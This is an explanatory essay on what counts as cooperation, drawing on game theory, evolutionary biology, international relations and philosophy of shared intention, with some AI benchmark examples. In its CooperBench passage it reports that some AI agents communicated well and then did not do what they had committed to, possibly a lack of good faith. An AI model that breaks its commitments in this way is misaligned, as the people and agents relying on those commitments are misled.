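# Why behaviour that raises a group's welfare need not count as cooperation

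## What a gain for the group shows and what it leaves open

Several agents can interact and end up better off without having cooperated, even in very simple cases. Yet researchers who study cooperation in biology, economics, political science and, more recently, artificial intelligence often infer it from this result.

Take three predators on the same plain. Each of them, chasing an animal alone, succeeds one time in ten. When all three happen to chase the same animal, it swerves away from one and into the path of another, and they bring it down five times in ten. Suppose they eat equal shares. Over ten rounds the three now eat five animals where they used to eat three, so every one of them is better off. Yet each predator simply runs at the prey because it wants a meal, exactly as it would if the other two were not there. (The numbers are only an illustration; whether real packs hunt like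 this is a question for fieldwork.)

*Group welfare* is the sum, or another stated aggregate, of what the members of a group gain. In the example it rises from three animals to five. An *outcome-based measure* scores cooperation only by results of this kind, such as group welfare or joint reward. By that measure the three predators cooperate. Most people would hesitate to agree, probably because the word "cooperate" usually implies an answer to more than one of these questions:

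- Did the group gain?
- Did the members' actions depend on one another?
- Did the members act for the sake of the gain?

The number of kills shows only whether the group gained. It doesn't show whether there was *coordination*, which means actions that depend on one another in time, place or role, whatever the agents aim at. Three animals that each run straight at the prey hardly coordinate, although each one's path is affected by the others because the prey is dodging them all. If each predator instead watches the other two and heads for the gap where the prey will break out, because it has its best chance of a meal there, the three are coordinating, but each is still acting entirely selfishly. One predator might also wait at the mouth of a gully to keep the prey within reach of the others, even though it will hardly ever make the catch there itself. This looks much more like acting for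 the sake of the joint catch, but if the blocker eats a full share of the carcass, it still has a selfish reason to block. All of these hunts could have the same success rate of five in ten.

People can also aim at the common good without coordinating. Two villagers who each clear the village drains at night, neither knowing about the other, both act for the common good. If they clear the same drain, the village benefits no more than if only one of them had gone out.

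### Counting too much and counting too little

An outcome-based measure counts *accidental mutual benefit*, a gain to several agents that none of them aimed at, as cooperation. This matters mainly for predicting behaviour. Suppose predators that have hunted together can now eat more easily by hanging back and stealing from whichever one makes the kill. A predator that only ever wanted its own meal will hang back, while one that cared about the joint catch might not, and past kills don't show which kind a predator is. The same problem arises with AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI, argues in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that researchers who don't know what caused cooperation in an experiment cannot conclude how the agents would behave outside it.

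The measure can also miss cooperation, because a joint effort can fail. *CooperBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that write software, asks two agents to each build one feature in the same body of code, where the features may conflict. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, succeeded in only 25% of these paired tasks, around 50% lower than a single agent that built both features. This rate does not show how well the pairs cooperated, because a pair that worked hard at it but produced code that doesn't fit together gets the same zero as a pair that ignored each other. Some agents communicated effectively and then did not do what they had committed to. That might be a lack of skill or something closer to a lack of good faith, and the success rate cannot separate the two. *CooperBench* defines cooperation as work towards a shared goal, in which one agent may altruistically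 help with another's job. Since that definition concerns aims and conduct, it is a little odd that the headline number measures results.

### Four players and two games

Two small games show the problem precisely. In each game, two players choose a move, C or D, without seeing the other's choice. C conventionally stands for "cooperate" and D for "defect", but for now they are only labels. These are the payoffs to one player; the games are symmetric, so the partner's payoffs follow the same rule.

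| Own move, partner's move | Harmony game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | 4 | 3 |
| C, D | 2 | 0 |
| D, C | 3 | 5 |
| D, D | 1 | 1 |

In the harmony game, C earns exactly one point more than D, whatever the partner does. *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* (2016) defines the game more generally as one in which C is the only strict best response to both C and D. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) therefore concludes that the game poses no dilemma for the evolution of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, D earns two points more than C against a partner who plays C and one point more against a partner who plays D, even though both players get 3 if they both play C and only 1 if they both play D. Researchers commonly use the two games side by side. For example, *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) uses both, along with two others,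 to study agents built on language models.

Now let four different players loose on these games, over many rounds.

- A selfish player picks whichever move earns it more in the current round.
- An equal weigher adds the partner's payoff to its own and maximises the total.
- A tit-for-tat player opens with C and afterwards copies the partner's previous move.
- A fixed-rule player always plays C.

In the harmony game, the selfish player chooses C because it earns 4 rather than 3 if the partner plays C, and 2 rather than 1 if the partner plays D. The equal weigher also chooses C, because the joint total is then 8 rather than 5 if the partner plays C, and 5 rather than 2 if the partner plays D. Tit-for-tat opens with C and continues as long as the partner does the same. The fixed rule plays C without any calculation. Any two of the four will therefore play C in every round and earn 8 points between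 them, so an observer cannot tell from their moves or their joint score which rules they are following.

The same observed behaviour and result are consistent with several different dispositions or aims, which is a simple case of *underdetermination*. More data of the same kind would not help, because we would learn no more about these players' aims from a thousand rounds of the harmony game than from ten.

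A different game, the prisoner's dilemma, does separate the selfish player from the other three. Facing a partner who plays C, the selfish player switches to D because 5 beats 3. The equal weigher still compares totals, 6 for C against 5 for D, and stays with C. The other two also stay with C. Two selfish players now earn a total of 2 points per round, while any pair of the others earns 6.

That leaves three players who still look alike, and telling them apart takes further tests. If the partner plays D once, tit-for-tat answers with D in the next round, while the equal weigher and the fixed rule continue to play C. If the payoff for playing D against C is then raised from 5 to 7, the equal weigher switches to D because the total is now 7, compared with 6 for C, while the fixed rule stays with C.

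| Player | Harmony game, partner plays C | Prisoner's dilemma, partner plays C | Prisoner's dilemma, round after partner's D | Payoff of 7 for D, partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | C | D | D | D |
| Equal weigher | C | C | C | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C |
| Fixed rule | C | C | C | C |

Four situations are enough for these four players only because the list of players was short and known in advance. An observer who meets an unfamiliar animal or program has no such list.

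The selfish player in the table is also short-sighted. Suppose instead that it looks ahead, that its partner plays tit-for-tat, and that after each round there is a probability p of another one. If it plays D now and C in the next round, it gets 5 and then 0, because the partner retaliates once. If it plays C both times, it gets 3 and 3. Staying with C is better when 3 + 3p > 5, that is, when p is above two thirds. (Staying with C is better than defecting for good when p is above only one half.) Now compare a player with no foresight who gives the partner's payoff a weight w relative to its own. Against a partner who plays C, it values C at 3 + 3w and D at 5 + 0w, so it plays C when w is above two thirds. This is the same condition, with w in place of p. A tit-for-tat partner copies the player's last move, so a player that plays C next round will then get the payoff its partner gets in this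 one. A selfish player that looks ahead therefore has to take its partner's payoff into account.

So even a prisoner's dilemma played repeatedly with the same partner does not cleanly separate concern for others from calculation. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) finds both sources of mutual cooperation in simulated agents. In its main comparison, agents needed an "empathic weighting" of 0.50 to reach 80% mutual cooperation, however many steps ahead they planned. But when an agent's model of its partner predicted strong reciprocity, deeper planning alone could produce a large rise in cooperation, although the paper stresses that planning adds no concern for the other.

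A population's cooperation rate similarly reveals little about which strategies produced it. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* simulated competition between strategies in populations of 100, with eight runs per game. The share of C moves settled at about 80% in the prisoner's dilemma and 89% in the harmony game, each with a standard error of around four points, so the gap between the games is not much larger than the noise. But the most common strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was a variant of tit-for-tat, with about a fifth of the population, while in the harmony game it was "always C", with 44.5%.

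### From one act to a disposition

People often want to know an agent's *cooperativeness*, its disposition to act for joint benefit across situations. A single beneficial act is weak evidence of that disposition. In *Sex differences in cooperativeness*, an experiment with Buryats in southern Siberia, 194 people each played four prisoner's dilemmas, with a different partner each time. Only 39% made the same choice all four times, while 43% made the same choice three times and 18% split evenly.

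Participants chose C in 45% of all decisions. If everyone had chosen at random with that probability, about 13% would have made the same choice all four times and about 37% would have split evenly. In fact 39% made the same choice every time, so people do seem to carry something stable from one partner to the next. But for most of them, one observed choice would have been an unreliable guide to the other three. The consistency could also come from a stable habit of defecting, since the 39% includes people who chose D every time.

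All four rounds used the same game, which is a weak test of a disposition that should hold across situations. According to *Greater effects of mutual cooperation and defection on subsequent cooperation*, researchers in several earlier studies found that people who cooperate in one kind of experimental game tend to cooperate in others, and argued for a general pro-social trait. The paper says that consistency across domains still needs confirming. The definition is no more settled for artificial agents. *Cooperative Agents*, teaching material from the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls a formal definition of a cooperative agent "tricky" and an ongoing area of research.

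### The case for scoring results anyway

Outcome-based measures are still reasonable, because observers can count meals, payoffs and finished tasks but can't see an aim. With software, it may be unclear whether there is an aim at all. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), a theoretical paper about people who hand decisions over to agents, notes that "utility" and "welfare" in their ordinary senses may be absent from artificial agents, or at least inaccessible. This is a problem for outcome-based measures too, since group welfare requires members who can gain something. The natural fix is to count what the people behind the agents gain, which is still easier to check than a program's motives.

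A researcher can also compare results for a flock, a market and a team of robots on one scale, or at least for two versions of the same team, provided that the aggregate is explicit. It must be explicit because the ranking can depend on it. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoff of 7, the total is 7 when one player exploits the other and only 6 under mutual C, so a researcher who adds up payoffs will rank exploitation above mutual C. A researcher who looks at the worse-off player's payoff will rank mutual C higher.

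Results are very often what designers want. As the Cooperative AI Foundation points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, someone who runs a platform where other companies' AI agents trade with one another may have little control over what those agents pursue. It makes sense for that person to ask which rules lead to good outcomes, whatever the agents are like inside.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out cooperative AI as a field, is probably the most influential statement of this outlook in AI research. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues scope the field as research that helps humans and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, and consider this problem "relatively well defined and unambiguous" for any given situation and set of agents. In a footnote, they suggest treating cooperation as a set of actions with a Pareto-superior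 outcome (someone is better off and nobody worse off) where a Pareto-inferior outcome was possible. They therefore hold that greater cooperation improves the welfare of those who cooperate "by definition", though they say it may harm outsiders.

Under the footnote's wording, two selfish players in the harmony game who never consider each other have cooperated, because mutual C gives them 4 each and mutual D would have given them 1 each. The paper's wording is narrower elsewhere. Its abstract describes problems of cooperation as ones in which agents "seek" to improve their joint welfare, which brings in an aim, and its introduction adds that they are not easily able to do so, which would exclude the harmony game. This looseness matters little for the research programme, which is about hard cases where selfish play rarely produces a good joint result, but it becomes a problem when someone treats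 a good joint result in an easy case as evidence that an agent is cooperative.

One response is to choose the cases more carefully. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest for agents built on language models, restricted to scenarios where an agent does well if and only if it takes up opportunities for mutual gain. The agents face unfamiliar partners and settings, so a memorised routine like "always C" should not do well. The score is the proportion of agents in the scenario that play strategies the designers had classed as cooperative beforehand, so the designers don't have to compare one agent's welfare with another's. This is a sensible way to test a skill, but the contest is not built to tell a clever egoist from an agent that cares about the others, because an egoist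 that can reach its own goal only through mutual gain has every reason to pursue it.

Joint reward is a crude measure of cooperation, but the alternative is often no measure at all. In *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026) complain that researchers tend to take an "I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it" approach when they judge how cooperative a sequence of actions is. Two observers who count joint reward will at least get the same answer. But Barnett et al. also object to the existing formal definitions, which they think lead to category errors and wrong conclusions. They propose comparing what an agent brings about with what a self-interested agent would have brought about in its place.

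## Definitions from biology and political science

Some older definitions exclude accidental benefit without requiring goodwill or a shared aim. A common definition in evolutionary biology depends on why a behaviour persists, and an influential one in international relations depends on whether anyone changed their behaviour because of someone else.

### Benefits that help to explain the behaviour

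Evolutionary biologists find cooperation puzzling because helping others seems to leave the helper with fewer offspring, so natural selection should eliminate helpers. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) tried to clarify the vocabulary used to discuss this puzzle. They call a behaviour cooperation if it benefits another individual and natural selection favours it at least partly because of that benefit. They measure a behaviour's effects in offspring over a lifetime, so the definition applies to bacteria as well as to people.

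West and colleagues' main example of what their definition of cooperation excludes is an elephant producing dung. The elephant benefits from emptying its gut and a dung beetle gains a meal, so both are better off. But the elephant would have to get rid of its waste even if there were no beetles. The beetle's gain doesn't explain why elephants produce dung, so they don't call it cooperation.

The size of a benefit does not determine whether the behaviour that produces it counts as cooperation. UC Merced's *Elephant Dung Piles are Crucial to Biodiversity, Study Shows* (2026) describes a 15-year field experiment in which removing elephants sharply reduced the number and diversity of dung beetles, and other herbivores could not fill the elephants' role. The elephants are not cooperating with the beetles, even though the beetles depend heavily on them.

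Only the beetle benefits from the dung, so West and colleagues add a case where both sides benefit. Suppose two species of bacteria, A and B, each feed on the other's waste. Each would excrete the waste anyway, so this isn't cooperation either. It would be cooperation if A evolved to produce extra waste because a better-fed B produces more of what A eats.

Suppose A uses 1 unit of energy to produce an extra unit of waste, and B's response brings A 3 units back. Natural selection favours the extra unit only because B gains from it and responds. If B stopped responding, A would lose 1 unit each time and the extra production would die out over the generations, but A's ordinary waste would continue. So the flow of food from A to B can be part cooperation and part accident, and someone who measures it on a single afternoon can't tell how much of it is cooperation.

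"Because of the benefit" doesn't mean that the behaviour is selfless. As Bergstrom, Bronstein and colleagues note in *Group Report*, Darwin wrote in 1859 that a structure formed exclusively for the good of another species would "annihilate" his theory. The recipient's benefit must in turn help the actor or relatives who carry copies of its genes. It can help the actor directly, as with the bacteria, or because others reward helpers and punish cheats. The definition therefore covers all altruism, which in this literature means behaviour that reduces the number of offspring the actor has over its lifetime, but only some of the behaviour that benefits both sides.

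West and colleagues consider what maintains a behaviour as well as how it began. If A's extra waste started as a useless mutation but persists because B repays it, it now counts as cooperation. They compare this to the distinction between signals and cues. A mouse rustling in dry leaves gives an owl a cue, because the owl can use the sound but the rustling didn't evolve to inform owls. An alarm call is a signal if it evolved because of its effect on the animals that hear it.

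### Investing in someone else's by-products

A *by-product benefit*, such as elephant dung, is something others gain from an act that already benefits the agent. Connor (1995), in *The Benefits of Mutualism*, credits the idea to Brown (1983) and West-Eberhard (1975), and adds that the agent gives up nothing extra to provide the benefit.

Connor first published his own idea, *pseudo-reciprocity*, in 1986. In pseudo-reciprocity, one agent gives something up to help another, because the other will then do more of something that serves its own interests and happens to benefit the first agent too. For example, African birds called oxpeckers feed on the ticks of impala and other large mammals, which benefit as a by-product because they lose parasites. Impala also behave in ways that let the birds reach awkward places such as the inside of the ear, and Connor counts this as an investment by the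 impala.

Ordinary reciprocity is riskier than pseudo-reciprocity because if A helps B in the hope that B will later make a sacrifice to help A, B can take the help and give nothing back. An oxpecker can withhold its service only by leaving the ticks uneaten and going hungry. Connor therefore says that neither side can cheat in pseudo-reciprocity. By West and colleagues' definition, the impala's help to the bird is arguably cooperation while the bird's feeding is not, so the answer to whether they cooperate may differ between the two animals.

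Real relationships often mix reciprocity and pseudo-reciprocity. *New paper* (2023), a researcher's post about a review of these models, calls the choice between them a false dichotomy. If you help a friend survive, your friend becomes more willing to help you in return and is still alive to do it. Your friend might also notice the next predator before you do.

### Harmony, cooperation and discord

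In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) asks how governments can cooperate when no single country dominates. He first distinguishes cooperation from *harmony*, a situation in which agents who pursue only their own ends also further everyone else's. His example is the idealised competitive market, where each person's pursuit of profit is supposed to benefit everyone else. In such a world, he says, cooperation is unnecessary and may even do harm, for example if sellers conspire against buyers.

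Keohane defines cooperation as occurring when actors "adjust their behavior to the actual or anticipated preferences of others". He and Robert Axelrod, another political scientist, used the same definition in a 1985 article. Kenneth Oye took a similar view in 1986. According to the notes in adambrown.info's *Explaining cooperation under anarchy*, he held that the concept of cooperation doesn't apply to the harmony game.

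Keohane's classification works in steps:

1. Take the policies that governments would follow if each ignored the interests of the others. If the others regard these policies as helping them reach their own goals, the result is harmony, and nobody needs to adjust anything.
2. If the others regard the policies as a hindrance, look for attempts to adjust. If nobody makes any, the result is discord.
3. If somebody does make an attempt, look at whether the policies become more compatible. If they do, the result is cooperation. If the attempt meets resistance, the result is conflict over policy, and the discord continues.

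Keohane illustrates this with trade between friendly countries. Some industries lose out to foreign competitors, and governments tend to protect the ones with political influence at home, which pushes the costs abroad. A naive observer might overlook this and expect harmony, because consumers get cheaper goods and exporters get bigger markets.

Suppose country A's steelworks are losing customers to country B's. A's government, worried about votes in its steel towns, puts a 20% tariff on imported steel, and B's mills start to lay off workers. This is not harmony, and if both governments leave things as they are, it is discord. B's government might instead threaten to put a tariff on A's wheat unless A lowers its steel tariff. If A cuts the tariff to 5% and B drops the threat, the two have cooperated. If A refuses and B taxes the wheat, they are still in discord, probably on worse terms than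 before.

Keohane deliberately describes threats as part of cooperation. He thinks promises combined with threats often work better than persuasion and good example alone. He also thinks cooperation is a reaction to conflict or the prospect of it, so on his account two countries whose interests fit together perfectly never cooperate, however much they gain from each other.

Keohane is less clear about how much adjustment is enough. He introduces cooperation as something that requires "a process of negotiation", but on the next page he says that it need not involve bargaining or negotiation. A government can defer to another, or soften a measure to spare a partner. It can even move its policy towards what another government prefers without regard for the effect on that government. This last kind of adjustment seems to differ from harmony only in that the policy changed in response to the other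 country.

The definition depends partly on what people think, since governments have preferences and must regard one another's policies as helpful or harmful. But it doesn't require them to care about one another or share a goal. Each can pursue what it sees as its own interest throughout.

### A flock and two tariff cuts

The two definitions come from fields that rarely talk to each other, so it is worth trying them on the same cases.

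If a hawk takes exactly one bird, at random, from any flock it attacks, each bird in a flock of ten has a 10% chance of being the victim. When an eleventh bird joins, everyone's risk falls to about 9.1%, assuming that a bigger flock doesn't attract more hawks. The newcomer joins because it would be the only target if the hawk found it alone. The other ten birds are safer too, but that isn't why joining benefits the newcomer. Their added safety is therefore a by-product, and joining isn't cooperation in West and colleagues' sense. It is harmony in Keohane's terms, if we stretch them to cover animals that don't have policies.

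It would be different if a bird put itself at a disadvantage to keep its flockmates alive because a bigger flock would protect it later. West and colleagues count a similar case as cooperation, in which an animal in a cooperatively breeding species may help rear young that aren't its own because larger groups survive or forage better.

Suppose that country A cuts its steel tariff because its own carmakers want cheaper steel. Country B's mills gain, but A's government didn't consider them. Under Keohane's scheme, this is harmony, at least as far as steel is concerned. It isn't cooperation by analogy with West and colleagues' definition either. Natural selection doesn't act on tariffs, but the parallel test is whether the benefit to B helps explain why A adopted the policy or why A keeps it, and it doesn't.

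In the last case, A makes the same cut because B has promised to lower its wheat tariff in return. B's gain now explains A's policy, because B made the promise to get that gain. This is cooperation under both definitions, although A may be just as selfish as before.

| Case | Do others gain? | West and colleagues | Keohane |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bird joins a flock for its own safety | Yes | Not cooperation | Harmony, by analogy |
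| A cuts its steel tariff to please its carmakers | Yes | Not cooperation, by analogy | Harmony |
| A cuts its steel tariff in exchange for B's cut on wheat | Yes | Cooperation, by analogy | Cooperation |

Either tariff cut could result in the same amount of steel crossing the border. A policy can also move from one row of the table to another without any visible change. For example, A's carmakers might lose interest after a few years, and the government might keep the tariff low only because B would otherwise retaliate. The policy would then count as cooperation under both definitions, because B's interests explain why it survives.

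The definitions agree here, but they don't cover the same cases. Keohane's doesn't obviously apply to bacteria, which don't have preferences in any ordinary sense. West and colleagues' definition is hard to apply to anything new, such as a trade deal that two ministers devised last week, which has a cause but no history of selection.

### Do by-products count after all?

Many biologists would disagree with the "not cooperation" in the first row. Michael Mesterton-Gibbons, Lee Dugatkin and Tim Clutton-Brock, for example, treat by-product mutualism as one way animals cooperate. *The reciprocity controversy* (Carter, 2014) defines by-product mutualism as incidental mutual benefits, which roughly describes the two bacteria before A starts to produce extra waste.

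Other authors classify acts by their effects, and this usage is still current. Foster (2008), in *Altruism*, counts an act as cooperation if it benefits the recipient, whether or not it also benefits the actor. Bronstein and Sridhar (2024), in *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species*, quote both the selection-based definition and one based on a shared goal. For their own paper, they define cooperation between species as interactions that benefit two or more species at the same time.

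There are decent reasons to count by-product benefits as cooperation. By-products create no temptation to cheat, so we should expect them to be common in nature, and biologists who leave them out may spend too much time on rarer, more puzzling cases. A definition based on effects also lets biologists describe what animals do before knowing why they do it. West and colleagues themselves make a similar argument against reserving "cooperation" for acts that increase the actor's own reproduction. One of their reasons is that biologists call a species a "cooperative breeder" without having settled whether helpers gain directly or through their relatives. But if biologists can use the term without settling that question, it's not obvious why they should have to rule out by-products before using it.

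One of West and colleagues' own examples is awkward for them here. In a group of two, a contributor pays a cost of 2 to produce something worth 6, which the pair shares equally. (Their paper uses x for the cost, and I have no attachment to 2 beyond convenience.)

The contributor gets 3 back, so it ends up 1 ahead even if its partner does nothing, and the partner gains 3. If both contribute, each ends up 4 ahead. This is a harmony game, because a player always does better by contributing: it gains 4 instead of 3 if its partner contributes, and 1 instead of 0 if its partner doesn't.

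West and colleagues call the contributors "cooperators". But a contributor gains more from its own half of the product than it loses by contributing, so it would benefit even if the other half vanished. Unless the contributor and its partner are related, the partner's share doesn't seem to help explain why the behaviour spreads, which would make that share a by-product under the paper's own definition. The example is meant to show that such behaviour needn't be altruistic, but it also suggests how easily even careful authors use "cooperation" for anything that benefits a group.

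The elephant example is also a weaker argument against the broad view than it seems, because someone who counts by-product mutualism as cooperation can still exclude the elephant on the grounds that the beetle gives it nothing in return. The two bacteria that live on each other's ordinary waste are a harder case, and intuitions about whether they cooperate probably differ.

The boundary between by-products and investments may also shift over time. *Why mutual helping in most natural systems is neither conflict-free nor based* (2016) argues that even small differences in the by-products partners provide will lead animals to evolve a preference for better partners, and then to invest in partners and monitor them. If so, biologists have good reason to study by-products and investments together, but they still need separate words to describe how one turns into the other.

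Much of this dispute is about the word "cooperation", and a biologist can use it broadly without error as long as everyone knows what it covers. The narrower definition is more useful for predicting what happens when circumstances change, because only A's extra waste depends on B's response.

### Hidden histories and hidden pressure

West and colleagues admit that it can be hard to decide whether a behaviour that benefits both sides is cooperation. Nobody was there to watch the selection happen. With pairs such as groupers and moray eels, which hunt together, nobody can rerun evolution without the partner. (Trained software agents are easier in this respect, since researchers can record or repeat the training.)

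Biologists do have indirect evidence. The catalpa tree secretes nectar from its leaves, which attracts insects that attack the eggs and larvae of its main herbivore. Connor reports that damaged leaves secrete more nectar than undamaged ones, as we would expect if the nectar serves to recruit defenders. Some acacias that ants defend have lost the chemical defences that their undefended relatives still have, so the ants' protection has evidently shaped the trees' evolution. That loss shows that the acacias have adapted to receiving a benefit, but not that they have evolved to provide one.

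That difference matters for flocks too. Connor excludes accidental associations from mutualism, such as when a plant that leaks nutrients happens to grow beside one with protective thorns. But he includes an association if one party has a trait that seems modified to obtain benefits from the other, and mere attraction to the other's company can be enough. A mixed flock whose members evolved to seek each other out would pass Connor's test but fail West and colleagues' test, unless the birds had also evolved to do something for one another.

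Connor concedes that his line is blurry. If a cow evolved a call to summon birds that eat its flies, he would count that as mutualism. But he thinks we might not recognise it as such if the cow merely wandered over to a pasture with more birds in it.

People often cooperate in experiments with strangers they will never meet again, even when they gain nothing by it. West and colleagues suggest that this tendency evolved because cooperating generally benefited the cooperator, and that it persists in the laboratory even when it brings no benefit. The definition classifies a trait by how it affected its bearers' ancestors, so even when that history is known, it doesn't show what a particular person is trying to do or how that person would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

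Keohane's test is hard to apply when governments hide their reasons. Because he includes anticipated preferences, a government can adjust to a threat that nobody has made yet and publicly claim that it acted for domestic reasons. The opposite may also happen, since a government that was going to cut a tariff anyway has an incentive to present the cut as a concession and ask for something in return. A researcher who relied on official statements would get both cases wrong. Keohane considered compiling a data set of separate acts and scoring each for its degree of cooperation, but worried that this would isolate the acts from the beliefs and expectations that give them their meaning.

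The researcher needs to know what the government would have done if it had ignored its partner. This isn't quite the same as what a selfish government would have done, because one with any foresight pays close attention to its partner's threats.

Neither definition excludes coercion. Keohane says explicitly that a dominant power and its dependants can cooperate, and West and colleagues count behaviour that others enforce through punishment as cooperation. Suppose A threatens B with an embargo unless B opens its market, and B gives in. Compared with before the threat, A gains 2 and B loses 5. B has adjusted its policy, A regards the new policy as helpful, and B keeps it because it benefits A. This is cooperation by Keohane's definition and, by analogy, by West and colleagues', even though the two countries together are 3 worse off. Anyone who would call this bullying rather than cooperation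 will want a definition that takes B's intentions into account.

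## Definitions that require a shared intention

Many philosophers hold that people cooperate only if they have an intention to do something together, usually called a *shared intention*, and not just separate intentions that happen to fit. Such a definition can distinguish between cases in which the behaviour and the payoffs are identical. It might also explain why it sounds wrong to say that a country cooperates when it opens its market only to escape an embargo.

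### The same run across the park

The best-known case comes from John Searle's *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990). It starts to rain, and people scattered across a park run to the only shelter. Each would do so whatever the others did. In a second version, the people are dancers in an open-air ballet whose choreography brings them all to the shelter, and their movements could be the same as in the first.

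Searle concludes that the intentions must differ because the movements don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains that each dancer's intention to run depends on a further intention about the group, something like "we are performing this part of the piece". The runners have no such intention, though they may still coordinate a little because people try not to collide.

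The two groups would respond differently to a change in circumstances. If the rain stopped halfway, the runners would slow down and the dancers would carry on. If somebody fell, the other dancers might have to cover the gap, while the other runners could just go round. Anyone who tries to infer intentions from behaviour has to look for differences like these.

The park case has little bearing on group welfare, since no runner makes any other runner drier. Another of Searle's examples, which Ludwig (2007) discusses at length in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, does involve a joint product. Smith pours, Jones stirs, and the result is a hollandaise sauce. They may be making it together, or Jones may have noticed Smith pouring and taken the chance to stir while Smith paid no attention. Each may even think he is exploiting the other's inattention. In that case,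 both intend their two actions to produce a sauce, and the sauce may turn out well, but they aren't making it together in the relevant sense.

### Graduates who get rich for humanity's sake

Searle's second case builds on Adam Smith. AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith* quotes the passage from *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) in which we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not to their benevolence. Elsewhere in the book, Smith describes a merchant who invests at home because he thinks his money is safer there, and who seeks the most valuable use of it for the sake of profit. His country benefits too, and Smith says that an "invisible hand" leads him to promote "an end which was no part of his intention". The country's gain is a by-product benefit, and Keohane's idealised market produces benefits in the same way.

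Searle imagines business school graduates who have all studied this theory and believe it. Unlike the merchant, they intend the wider benefit. Each sets out to get rich because he thinks this is the best way to help humanity, and each knows that the others think so too. In one version, they do this without any agreement. In the other, they first make a pact to help humanity together by each pursuing his own profit. Searle thinks that only the graduates with the pact have a collective intention.

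The version without a pact is meant as a counterexample to an analysis that Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller published in 1988. They held, roughly, that I intend to do something with my group if three things are true:

1. I intend to do my part.
2. I believe that the conditions for success are in place.
3. I believe that the members mutually believe this.

The graduates without a pact seem to satisfy the analysis. Each intends to do his part in helping humanity, expects it to work, and knows that the others expect the same. Yet they don't appear to be doing anything together. Searle argues that you can't construct a collective intention out of individual intentions and beliefs, however many you add. Requiring each graduate to intend to do his part *in a joint activity* doesn't solve the problem, because the analysis was supposed to explain joint activity. He therefore treats collective intention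 as a basic kind of mental state, which exists in individual heads and not in any group mind.

A person can have a collective intention without having a partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of somebody who thinks he is helping you push your stalled car when you are only stretching your calves against it. He has the intention even though you don't, and he would have it even if he were hallucinating you.

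Ludwig describes three inmates of widely separated institutions who each dream that an angel has given them a part in a plot to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge, with partners they must never meet. They escape, plant their explosives on the same day by coincidence, and destroy the bridge. Each intended to act with others, and together they did what each had intended, but it seems clear that they didn't do it together intentionally. So it isn't enough for everyone to have a cooperative intention, because those intentions can match by accident. If one organiser had recruited all three separately, Ludwig would count the explosion as something they did together intentionally, since each could then think of the others as the people this organiser had recruited.

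### Bratman's conditions

Michael Bratman's "Shared Cooperative Activity" (1992) tries to explain such activity in terms of ordinary individual intentions and how they must relate to one another, which Searle says is impossible. The activity has three features, as Hoffman (2003) sets out in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*. Two neighbours with a wall between their gardens can serve as an example.

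- Mutual responsiveness means that each participant adjusts to what the other intends and does. The neighbours lack it if they agree to start from opposite ends and then never look up, so that the two halves meet at different heights.
- Commitment to the joint activity means that each intends that they build the wall together. They lack it if each only wants a windbreak for his own vegetables and keeps an eye on the other's progress to save bricks.
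- Commitment to mutual support means that each is ready to help the other do his share. They lack it if they plan the wall together and keep pace with each other, but either would sit and wait if the other ran out of mortar, even with a spare bag at his feet.

In the last two cases the neighbours could end up with an excellent wall.

Bratman requires each participant to intend that "we" do the thing, under a description that doesn't already imply cooperation. This restriction is important, though Hoffman finds it somewhat superfluous. If I had to intend that we *cooperate* in building a wall, the definition of cooperation would contain the word it defines, and Searle would be right to call it circular.

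The participants must also intend that their detailed plans mesh. Suppose you and I both intend that we paint the house, but I plan to paint it green and you plan to paint it purple. We don't yet share an intention to paint the house. Our plans can differ at the start, but we must intend to make them compatible. If we both happened to buy green paint and neither of us would have compromised on the colour, our plans would fit only by accident, and Bratman's condition would exclude us.

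Michael Bratman gives the example of a trip to New York in what he calls the "Mafia sense". I intend that we go there, and I plan to get us there by kidnapping you and putting you in the boot of my car. This isn't shared cooperative activity, because your intentions play no part in my plan. Shared cooperative activity requires each participant to intend that the activity happen partly through the other's intentions.

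Finally, all of this must be common knowledge. Each of us knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Ludwig thinks that such requirements of mutual belief are both too weak and too strong. They are too weak because the graduates without a pact satisfy them. To show that they are also too strong, he describes two criminals who have agreed to stick to a cover story if the police catch them. The police offer each a lighter sentence for confessing, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. Under questioning, each comes to believe that the other will probably confess, but keeps his word anyway. They seem to have frustrated the investigation together, on purpose, although neither believed that the other was doing his part. This looks like a good counterexample to the idea that cooperation always requires confidence in one's partner. In Ludwig's own analysis, each participant instead intends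 that all of them bring about the result, as agents, by following a shared plan.

People can share an intention without acting for the same reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions rival parties that pass a law together even though each acts for reasons the other finds unacceptable. Even a thoroughly selfish person can share an intention with someone else, as long as they are prepared to let the other's plans constrain their own. So a shared intention rules out some kinds of accident, but it does not show that anyone cares about anyone else's welfare.

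### Carrying a table grudgingly

Tuomela (1993), in *What Is Cooperation?*, distinguishes the type of joint action people perform from the attitude with which they perform it. He calls a type of joint action cooperative if, leaving aside the burden of helping, each participant's interest in the action gives them a reason to help the others do their parts well. Carrying a table upstairs is an example, since a person who wants the table upstairs has a reason to help the other carrier hold it steady. Chess players have to agree to play, and may have to make sure that the opponent is able to play, but chess is not cooperative in this sense because a player who points out the opponent's best moves makes their own win less likely.

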